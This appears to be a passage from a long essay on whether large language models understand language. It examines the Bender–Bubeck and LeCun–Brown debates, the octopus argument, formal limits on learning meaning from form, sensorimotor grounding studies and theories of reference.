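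They might still disagree about whether the chatbot understands₁ anything. The viewer who mentioned home assistants thinks it does, because it maps language to an internal space of meanings, though perhaps not as well as people do. Bender would presumably deny that this mapping connects the words to anything outside language. That would be a real disagreement about internal representation and grounding, and it is the best reason to keep the first sentence on the list. Bubeck doesn't seem to have taken a position on it that evening.

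Bender objected that every benchmark is a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it. The phrase comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to exhibit everything in the whole wide world. *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, explains that the museum's categories are arbitrary and incomplete. Grover finally reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

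This objection applies at least as strongly to Bubeck's preferred method. An hour of conversation is a smaller sample of the world than most benchmarks, and the person choosing the questions may be hoping for good answers. But a questioner can change the numbers in a problem, ask for reasons and follow up on anything suspicious. BERT's high score fell sharply when researchers altered the questions in this way.

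One could test Bubeck's method by having experienced questioners predict how a model will do on new tasks. Bubeck should expect their predictions to be accurate, and Bender should expect them to be inaccurate. Neither result would change their answers about understanding. If the predictions were accurate, Bender could say that the questioners had learned to predict a text generator, as sailors learn to predict the wind. If they were inaccurate, Bubeck could conclude that people need to probe harder. So this disagreement is about how to investigate the models and is separate from the dispute over whether they understand.

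**Where to use chatbots.** Bender told the audience that refusing to use chatbots is important, especially in education, health care and the legal system, where she considers synthetic text worse than nothing. Bubeck advised people to try the tools and decide for themselves. Bender (2026) was still arguing for refusal in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, the slides for a February 2026 lecture, where she urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use “AI” in their teaching and scholarship.

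This disagreement may matter more to the public than any of the others. Researchers could study parts of it, for instance by comparing tenants who face eviction with a chatbot's help and tenants who face it with no help. But the outcome wouldn't show whether the chatbot understood the law, because a printed form might help the tenants without understanding anything, and a lawyer who understood the law perfectly might serve them badly. In her slides, Bender also objects to the industry's environmental impacts and labor practices, which would be just as bad if the models understood every word.

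Bender's dispute with Bubeck over understanding is therefore partly verbal, and probably more verbal than factual. They seem to apply the word to different things, and their clearest disagreement is over where to use chatbots, which is a separate question. Two other questions remain. One is whether anything in a model connects words to the world, which they barely discussed. The other is about generalization, which mattered more to Bubeck's answer than to Bender's.

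### LeCun and Brown

LeCun and Brown began much closer together. Levin opened with a quick round of questions, and the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?* give their answers. Brown said that language models understand meaning, and LeCun said that they "sort of" do. Brown said that the models are probably not conscious, and LeCun said that they are absolutely not. They later disagreed about future machines, but neither claimed that present ones have experiences.

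They also agreed about much of what the models could do. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that LeCun credited the models with superhuman knowledge in text form. Brown pointed out that Google's system had done better than all but about a dozen contestants at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that were new to it. He also cited research that found such models contain circuits for mathematics that nobody had programmed. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, LeCun didn't dispute any of this. He called the models' understanding superficial because it lacks a basis in physical reality.

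Removing "understand" is easier with LeCun's claims than with most people's, because he often names specific abilities or tasks instead. On a 2024 podcast (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said language models lacked several abilities, including reasoning, planning and lasting memory. In the debate with Brown, he gave clearing a dinner table and loading the dishwasher as an example of what a language model would never do. The disagreements that remain without the word are mostly predictions, and a year later some of them have results.

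**Will the models keep improving?** LeCun thought that progress in language models was saturating. Brown saw no sign of this and expected more data and computing power to bring further gains. Brown was right about mathematics and programming. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) found no new conceptual discovery by a language model, but by late 2026 there were many in mathematics.

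LeCun now makes a considerable exception for mathematics and software development. At an October 2026 press event in Seoul, he said that outside these fields, current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Still, the models' success in these fields doesn't show that predicting text was enough, since developers also trained them on problems whose answers a computer could check.

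**Does it matter how much data they need?** LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model with a small child. A large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each:

30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is nearly all the public text on the internet, and a person would need about half a million years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

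16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

The Decoder gives 20 megabytes per second, which would make the child's total ten times as large. LeCun was still using the comparison in late November 2026. The Chinese news site 新浪网 quotes him in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) as concluding that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic shows that text is a limited source, if a child takes in as much data through one sense by the age of four as the whole internet contains in writing. It doesn't show that children learn from less data than language models do, because the two totals are equal. In a separate argument about speed, LeCun said on the Big Technology Podcast that children grasp simple concepts like gravity from a "surprisingly small amount of data", and he often notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

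However, the number of bytes people receive is a poor measure of how much they can learn. Looking at a bedroom wall for hours supplies many bytes but teaches little. Children born blind receive none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data and still grow up with human-level intelligence, so vision can't be essential to it, although blind children do touch things, move around and hear.

A newborn also doesn't start from nothing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone attributes the brain's efficiency to its reward functions, genetically encoded signals that guide what it learns from. If he is right, part of the child's learning happened during evolution, and LeCun's count of waking hours doesn't include it.

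Brown himself replied that efficiency isn't what matters. LeCun likes to compare AI with animals, and once said in a lecture at Columbia Engineering that existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat does. Brown observed that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human in a year, but this doesn't make the cat smarter. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played far more games than any grandmaster could, and became better than all of them.

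So Brown can agree that the models need more practice than people do. He and LeCun disagree about whether this limits what the models can eventually achieve. The chess example supports Brown only in certain fields. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and with very little computation. Mathematics and programming are similar, in that a machine can check a proof or run a program. But nobody has a perfect simulation of a kitchen, and mistakes made while practicing in a real one break things.

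That suggests the two might really differ on whether models that need a lot of practice will stay behind people where practice is slow and expensive. LeCun's favorite evidence that they will is that no company has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He made the point again in Seoul, as the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This is some evidence, but it doesn't show whether the remaining problem is the amount of practice or the kind of training.

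**Does learning about the physical world require different training?** LeCun thinks it does. A language model's vocabulary is a finite list, but nobody could list everything that might happen in the next second of a video, because the leaves on a tree alone could move in endless ways. LeCun told the audience that researchers had spent 20 years trying to predict video pixel by pixel without producing systems that learn how the world works.

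LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), turns a scene into an abstract summary and then predicts the next summary. It can ignore the leaves and still predict that the branch will fall. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he admits he was surprised by how well a simple kind of prediction worked for text. His surprise fits his view that text is a special case, but it also shows that he has underestimated language models before.

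The prediction is that no system that learns mainly by predicting tokens will handle unfamiliar physical situations, however large it gets. A fair test would be to have such a system clear the table in a house it has never seen. In October 2026, LeCun said that no robot could yet do a task without any training for it. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, also reports that he said language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

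LeCun has a stake in this assessment because his company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion to build the alternative (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If nobody has a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and do the dishes, his approach hasn't produced one either. The prediction is still unresolved.

It may also become hard to say who won. Robotics researchers already use vision-language-action models, which typically extend a language model to take in camera images and output movements. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company, has proposed combining these models with ones that predict the results of actions, and cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, as 김 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. If such a combination learns to load a dishwasher, Brown could credit the language model and LeCun the other model. They would need to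 agree beforehand on what counts as a system that learns by predicting tokens.

In a 2026 debate described in French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?*, the computer scientist Eric Xing agreed with LeCun that AI needs models of the world but disagreed about how they should work. Xing wants such a model to check itself by reconstructing what it observed, a step that LeCun's JEPA leaves out. Neither position depends on what "understand" means.

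The dishwasher test could help settle the question LeCun and Brown were asked. If a robot running on a language model could handle any kitchen, LeCun would have little reason to keep saying "sort of". If such robots went on failing for decades, Brown could still point to the mathematics. But he also argued that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the universe. If a model had read everything and still couldn't tell which stack of plates would topple, that would be strong evidence against his argument. He might then weaken his claim to say that the model understands some things and not others, which is close to "sort of".

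Their dispute is therefore mostly substantive. They disagree about whether success with text and mathematics will carry over to the physical world, and about what training would make that happen. They also have a small verbal disagreement over how much a system can lack before "yes" becomes the wrong answer.

### Why the same question led to different disputes

The debaters' answers are a poor guide to these disagreements. Bubeck, arguing for "yes", called the models both parrot and spark, and LeCun, the skeptic, said "sort of". If these two had debated each other, they might have found little to disagree about on whether language models understand, though they could have argued at length about where the technology is going.

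LeCun can also sound much like Bender. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". But he means that the models will fail at certain tasks, and he is trying to build a machine that won't. A language model that succeeded at those tasks would prove him wrong. Bender objects to treating the manipulation of word forms as understanding at all, so a better score, or even a new theorem, would not answer her objection.

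If the viewer was right about Bender and home assistants, she could say that a kitchen robot understood "put the plates in the dishwasher" because it connected the words with plates. LeCun would be impressed for a different reason, that the robot handled the plates without breaking them.

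## The octopus argument: what can be learned from text alone

Bender's view that readers supply whatever sense a chatbot seems to make goes back to 2020. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she had been having "unending arguments on Twitter" with people who insisted that language models understand, and that the computational linguist Alexander Koller suggested ending them with a peer-reviewed paper. In that paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. The arguments continued after it was published.

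Two years later, the psychologist Piantadosi and the AI researcher Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that such systems have probably acquired some meaning already. Unlike most people who argue about this, both pairs defined their terms, so their dispute is a good one to test.

### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, finds the cable and listens in. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

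O handles small talk well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it knows that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so it writes that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. O can't help, and the bear eats A before she notices that she isn't talking to B. Bender and Koller say that O would otherwise have failed the Turing test at this point.

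The argument behind the story depends on two definitions. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a set M of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. If E is the set of all expressions and I is the set of all intents, then:

M ⊆ E × I

For Bender and Koller, to understand an expression e is to work out the speaker's intent i from it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for instance, concerns an actual window. Intents are always about something outside language, which for Bender and Koller can include bank accounts, computer file systems and imaginary worlds.

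Bender and Koller conclude that a learner given only text can't learn which expressions go with which intents, because text contains expressions but no intents. More text wouldn't help, however long the octopus listens. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, so their argument implies that no language model in this sense can learn meaning.

Bender and Koller add two stricter cases. In one, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no data showing what any program does with an input, and must predict what a new program will output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on a large set of photos, and must count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are "patently unfair" and say that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the model would need. In 2023,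 Bender updated the octopus story by placing the reader in the National Library of Thailand. The reader knows no Thai and may use every book there except those with pictures or any writing in another language.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume words get their meaning from the things they refer to. Words like "justice" and "wit" are meaningful although nobody can point to what they stand for. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist, or a perpetual motion machine, which couldn't exist.

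Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use pheromones. We would recognize all of these as stamps without having considered them before, so the stamps we have seen can't determine the concept. In each case, roughly, someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept of a stamp therefore depends on concepts such as payment. When credit cards came along, everyone knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

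Conceptual role theory holds that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. In a language model, these would be relations among internal states. If a model's states for "stamp", "letter" and "deliver" are related in roughly the way a person's are, then on this theory the model has part of each concept. Piantadosi and Hill infer that describing how developers trained the model can't rule this out, and that someone has to examine how its states relate to one another.

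Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might be enough to learn such relations. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text on the internet, so a learner may be able to work back from the text to the relations among those concepts. They think models have done this only in part. They agree that O lacks some aspects of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but compare O to a person who has an incomplete concept of water, rather than none, because they don't know that water is H₂O.

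This reply partly misses its target. The accordion and the perpetual motion machine are a problem for anyone who thinks that the meaning of a word is the thing it refers to. But Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers intend to get across, and they allow intents about things that don't exist. (Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate dispute.)

### The dispute without "meaning"

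We now bar "understand", "meaning", "comprehend", "make sense of" and "semantics". The subscript gambit fits this dispute well because each side has supplied a definition. Meaning₁ is Bender and Koller's set of pairs connecting expressions to what speakers intend, and meaning₂ is the pattern of relations among a system's internal states.

The two sides can then agree on a good deal:

- O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller say so, and Piantadosi and Hill accept it.
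- A model trained on text picks up some relations among concepts. Bender and Koller acknowledge that neural networks capture which words are similar, but they call this "a weak reflection of actual meaning".
- A system that also received pictures, or records of how people reacted to what was said, could learn more. Bender and Koller call this an exciting line of research.

They agree that the text-trained model has some of meaning₂ and that nobody has shown it the pairs that make up meaning₁. Whether that counts as "having meaning" depends on how "meaning" is defined. Bender and Koller foresaw this objection and replied that calling mere relations meaning "ignores a core function of language, which is to convey communicative intents". That is a good reason to care about meaning₁, but Piantadosi and Hill can accept that people use language to convey intents.

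Several writers have already run this part of the test. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that systems which deal only with form fail to understand "by definition". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) says language data is obviously enough if understanding means structural knowledge, but obviously not enough if it means the ability to act in the world. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five positions in the debate, which differ partly over whether the semantics they attribute to models is inferential or referential.

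The same dispute could start again over the word "intent". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning because the model cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions. Piantadosi and Hill think that models probably do plan what they write, at least implicitly. If we remove "intent" too, researchers can still look inside a model to investigate whether it represents what a reply is supposed to achieve before writing it.

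Even so, Bender and Koller disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about more than definitions. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would eventually be found out through what it writes. They also claimed that a reader who has only text cannot work out what people are using it to talk about. They called the attempt "hopeless", while Piantadosi and Hill think it can partly succeed. Neither the prediction nor the claim uses the barred words.

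### The catapult, the bear and three plus five

Bender and Koller tested their bear-attack example on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They wrote that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks, and the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt in which a survivalist gives the advice. In one continuation, he recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he said to place the sticks over your head, and then "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear".

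Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and printed five of its answers. Four of these were seven, six, ten and five, and the fifth contained no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

GPT-3 came out in June 2020, a month before the conference at which the paper appeared. It was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 and, like GPT-2, was trained only to predict text. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts told Quanta Magazine that he set out to expose it with some logic questions, but after several attempts had to admit to his research group that it was "much more than a party trick". The computer scientist Yejin Choi recalled that GPT-2's commonsense knowledge had been near zero and that GPT-3's was about two-thirds good. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill cited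 language models that solved complex quantitative problems. The paper's prediction about arithmetic was therefore wrong for the kind of system it was meant to cover.

The bear example is less clear. A third of GPT-3's common-sense responses were still bad, and bad advice could be dangerous to someone facing a bear. The leading chatbots of 2026 can give sensible advice about bears and find faults in a catapult design, but their developers have trained them on much more than predicting text. Bender and Koller had said that their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on data that goes beyond form. A current chatbot's success therefore doesn't refute them, but their argument now covers few of the systems people use. If a current model deletes the duplicate files in a folder when asked, it has connected the request with a file system, which is one of Bender and Koller's own examples of something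 outside language.

Bender and Koller's prediction went wrong partly because they thought a learner without meaning would have to memorize. They wrote that people constantly have new things to say, so such a learner would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner can also pick up regularities that cover new cases, as someone who has learned to add can work out sums they have never seen. O had heard only two castaways chatting, whereas GPT-3's training text contained a great many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller thought the amount of text was irrelevant. It doesn't affect whether the text contains any pairs of expressions and intents, but it made an enormous difference to how well the models did.

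None of this changed Bender's mind about understanding. In slides for a lecture, Bender (2025) still says of the octopus that "all that is learned is patterns in form". The 2020 paper suggests why. In it, Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any examples of translation. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it could instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same line of research in support of their own view.

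On Chalmers's test, then, the prediction about performance only half counts as part of the dispute. If the models had kept failing, Piantadosi and Hill would have lost much of their evidence and probably given way. But the models succeeded, and Bender's position didn't depend on their failing. Others hold a similar position. *Language writ large* grants that ChatGPT's answers are often indistinguishable from a person's, but holds that the model completely lacks the ability to connect words to things through the senses and the body.

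### A theorem about what assertions can teach

The claim about text has held up better than the prediction, but Bender and Koller made an exception to it. They granted that a model might learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Unit tests are short pieces of code that check whether a program works, and programs on GitHub often come with them. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Julian Michael also discussed unit tests in *To Dissect an Octopus*, his reply to the paper.

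Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from assertions if it had as many as it liked. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text surrounding it. The learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a context, and it always receives a true answer:

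ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

After a finite number of questions, the learner must store a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, then receives two of these representations and a context, and must determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, Merrill and colleagues say the learner can emulate the language. Emulation requires information about which expressions have equal values, but not about what the values are.

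They first prove that emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2+2 does in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through a list of all possible strings, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals 2+2. The first "yes" comes at 4, so it stores the position of 4 in the list. For 1+3 it also stops at 4 and stores the same position, while for 2+3 it stops at 5. The second program only has to compare the positions. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself.

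Their second theorem concerns expressions whose values depend on context, such as variables and pronouns. Suppose a programming language contains a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The expression leq() is true if a number n, given in the surrounding program, is less than M. The learner checks whether leq() has the same value as True when n is 1, 10 and 1,000, and each time the answer is yes. It can make only a finite number of checks. If M is infinite, leq() is true for every n, but if M is 1,001, leq() becomes false when n reaches 1,001. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it stores the same representations, which must give a wrong result in one of them. Other checks wouldn't help, because M could always be just above the largest n the learner tried.

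Merrill and colleagues adapt the example to English with the sentences "There is a number" and "n is less than it", but they don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They expect English to be harder than code, because what a word like "that" refers to can depend on things not mentioned in the text.

They regard the second theorem as strengthening Bender and Koller's case, and it does show that even unlimited true assertions may not be enough. But the standard is so strict that a learner that answered correctly for every n up to a trillion would still fail. If M has a known upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The learner fails because it has finite evidence about infinitely many cases, and this obstacle isn't specific to text. A person who could run these programs and watch what they print would get exactly the same information about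 M and be stuck in the same way.

The first theorem favors Piantadosi and Hill, since the learner discovers a whole system of relations without seeing what the expressions stand for. Bender and Koller can reply that the learner still doesn't know that 4 is the number of legs on a dog. They would both be right, because the learner would have a good deal of meaning₂ and no meaning₁. Real text is also much less helpful than the imaginary source of answers, because people write false things and often leave out what everyone can see.

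### Color, smell and movement

A good place to look for gaps in text is therefore among the things everyone can see, smell or do with their hands. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing the representations in text-trained models with those in systems that also have access to what the words are about. If nobody can measure a difference, we have little reason to think grounding matters.

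Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison with people in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two collections of ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, with about 4,400 words in common. People had rated, for example, how pleasant or exciting each word was and how much they experienced the thing it named by smelling it or moving their legs. The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions, but had to change "you experience" to "human beings experience" because a model kept answering that it had no body.

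GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each model and each kind of rating, the researchers asked whether the model agreed with individual people any less than those people agreed with one another. This table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that it did:

| What the ratings were about | Text-only models | Models also trained on images |
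|---|---|---|
| Seven qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and size | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Six senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Movements of five parts of the body | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The text-only models had trouble where Bender and Koller would expect, but they didn't fail completely. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a draft of the study, reported a correlation of 0.38 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's for movements of the foot and leg, compared with above 0.9 for pleasantness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model put the words in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

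Images may have supplied what text had left out, but these results don't settle the question. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in the ratings that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for only 26%. GPT-4 had all six successes in the last two rows of the table, while Gemini, which was also trained on images, had none. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Xu and colleagues mention that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this to support their conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result suggests that a model can learn more about the senses from text than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did.

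Newer experiments make it harder to say what is missing. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini. Although the model accepts images, its ratings for vision correlated slightly negatively with people's. They trained it further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On other words, the match between the model's overall arrangement of concepts and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. Training on ratings of the senses alone also improved the model's handling of movement. But when they presented the training data as questions and answers, the model's ratings improved much less.

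Both sides could claim this result. Piantadosi and Hill could say that the model already had most of the relations and needed only a little more training to express them, which would explain why training in one language carried over to another. They cite earlier work in which a few examples were enough to match a text-trained model's concepts to the things they describe. Bender and Koller could say that the ratings came from people who can smell and walk, and who supplied the information that ordinary text lacks. The poor results with questions and answers also suggest that the model may have learned something specific to giving ratings.

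Results also depend on how researchers question the models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites some studies in which models could approximate people's ratings of how much words involve emotions and the senses. The paper's own test instead had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, and it found a large, consistent gap between models and people in how closely they tied the concepts to experience. The study also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, inner states and social life. So models can have information about experience that they don't use when describing a concept freely.

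Text alone seems to teach a model a good deal about color. Piantadosi and Hill cite a finding that a text-trained model recovered key parts of the geometry of color, roughly which colors are close to which. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that language models can also reproduce people's associations between colors and adjectives, and ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers that text alone can contain "implicit grounding", because systems trained on text, images and sound arrive at similar structures. Bender and Koller could accept that these structures are similar and still say that the similarity is between patterns.

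Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth represented color concepts much as sighted people do. Few would deny that these people understand the word "red". So a person can learn a great deal about color from language, and understanding a word doesn't require the matching sense.

This doesn't show that language is enough by itself, since blind people have their other senses and learn to speak by interacting with other people. Bender and Koller stress the importance of interaction, citing a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, even though it had pictures as well as words. If that is a fair guide, O lacked someone to interact with as well as the sight of a coconut. But the report is about children, who hear far less language than a model is trained on.

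Bender and Koller's dispute with Piantadosi and Hill is therefore partly about how to use the word "meaning". They also disagree about how much a learner can recover from text about the things it describes, and the answer seems to vary from word to word. One could investigate this by training two models that differ only in whether they receive images, then comparing them on words such as "velvet" and "kick". If the text-only model did just as well, that would show that text contains more about touch and movement than Bender and Koller supposed, though they could still decline to call what the model had learned "meaning".

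## Whether a language model's words refer to things

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) avoid the word "understanding" in order "to steer clear of verbal disputes", because people disagree about how to define it and which abilities it includes. They ask instead about semantic competence, the abilities and knowledge that let a speaker use and interpret the meanings of expressions.

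They follow the philosopher Diego Marconi in dividing this competence into two parts. Inferential competence connects words with other words, and speakers show it by giving definitions, recognizing synonyms, translating and drawing conclusions. Referential competence connects words with things, and speakers show it by calling a furry animal a "cat" or fetching the hammer when asked.

This is a published use of the method of elimination, and it works well for inferential competence. The general definition still contains the word "meanings", but the list of behaviors doesn't need it, and nobody disputes that current models can paraphrase and translate. Referential competence is more controversial. People agree that a program without a camera or an arm can't fetch a hammer, but they disagree about whether the model's word "hammer" refers to hammers. Many philosophers think a word can refer to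 something its user couldn't recognize. The dispute is now about "refer" instead of "understand", so the test has to be repeated with "refer" removed.

### How a word can refer to something its speaker knows little about

Externalism about reference is the view, developed by Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's example is a person who knows nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches. If this person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person uses it. Externalists explain this by the word's history and by the speaker's willingness to let experts decide which trees are beeches.

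Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the idea to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet Luke has said something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

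Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name "Peano" goes back to Peano. A model trained on the sentence Luke read also got the name from that community. Its training text therefore has a history as well as a form, and the history can connect a word with a thing even if the model has no access to it.

This conflicts less with Bender and Koller than it seems to. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they ask only whether a model's words are connected to things, while Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn that connection from text. The octopus on the cable might use "coconut" to refer to coconuts and still be unable to tell a coconut from a rope.

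Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They say the crucial question is whether a model belongs to the speech community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Children have such intentions without ever thinking about reference, and ants don't have them, but it is harder to tell whether models do.

To make it more plausible that a language model belongs to our linguistic community, Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person, so nobody doubts that he can intend things. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that a model intends anything.

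### What training on feedback might add

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, require more than an inherited history for a model's words to refer to things. Their title adapts the "symbol grounding problem" that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up each symbol and find only more symbols. One can likewise ask how the vectors a language model computes with could be about anything unless a person interprets them that way.

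Coelho Mollo and Millière find five things that researchers call grounding, including links between words and sensory representations, links among words, and the common ground that two people establish in conversation. They argue that only referential grounding, a link between a representation and the thing it represents, would solve the problem. Drawing on theories that philosophers developed for animals, they set two conditions for it:

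1. An internal state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. The state must have the function of carrying that information, which means that evolution, learning or training kept it because it did so.

The second condition is meant to explain how a state can be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function. Similarly, a state whose function is to track a city's location can fail to track it.

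Models meet the first condition easily. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, and a model trained on text is in a similar position. The second condition is harder to meet because training on text rewards a model only for predicting the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can meet it through feedback on its answers. If judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, training will favor internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can have the same effect in limited domains, such as the moves of a board game.

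Others doubt that feedback matters that much. Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core semantic capabilities largely unaffected, since earlier GPT models had similar capabilities without it. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should decide whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that feedback gives a model a standard of success that depends on the world, even if its answers hardly improve. They say they never meant feedback to explain what models can do.

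A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If most of them think that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, they will reward a model for saying so. One could then say that training selected states for tracking the facts or for tracking the judges' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about exactly what a state represents misguided, but here the model made a mistake under the first description and not under the second. Their argument is stronger for training in which a computer checks a proof or runs a program, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

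### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers a "semi-formal proof" that a model's words can't attach to definite concepts. Nissani treats a language as a pair of mappings between a set K of N concepts and a set W of N words:

L: K → W and L⁻¹: W → K

The speakers' concepts and grammar also make some words likelier than others in any given context. The probability of word wᵢ in context cⱼ is:

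Pᵢⱼ = Pr(wᵢ | cⱼ)

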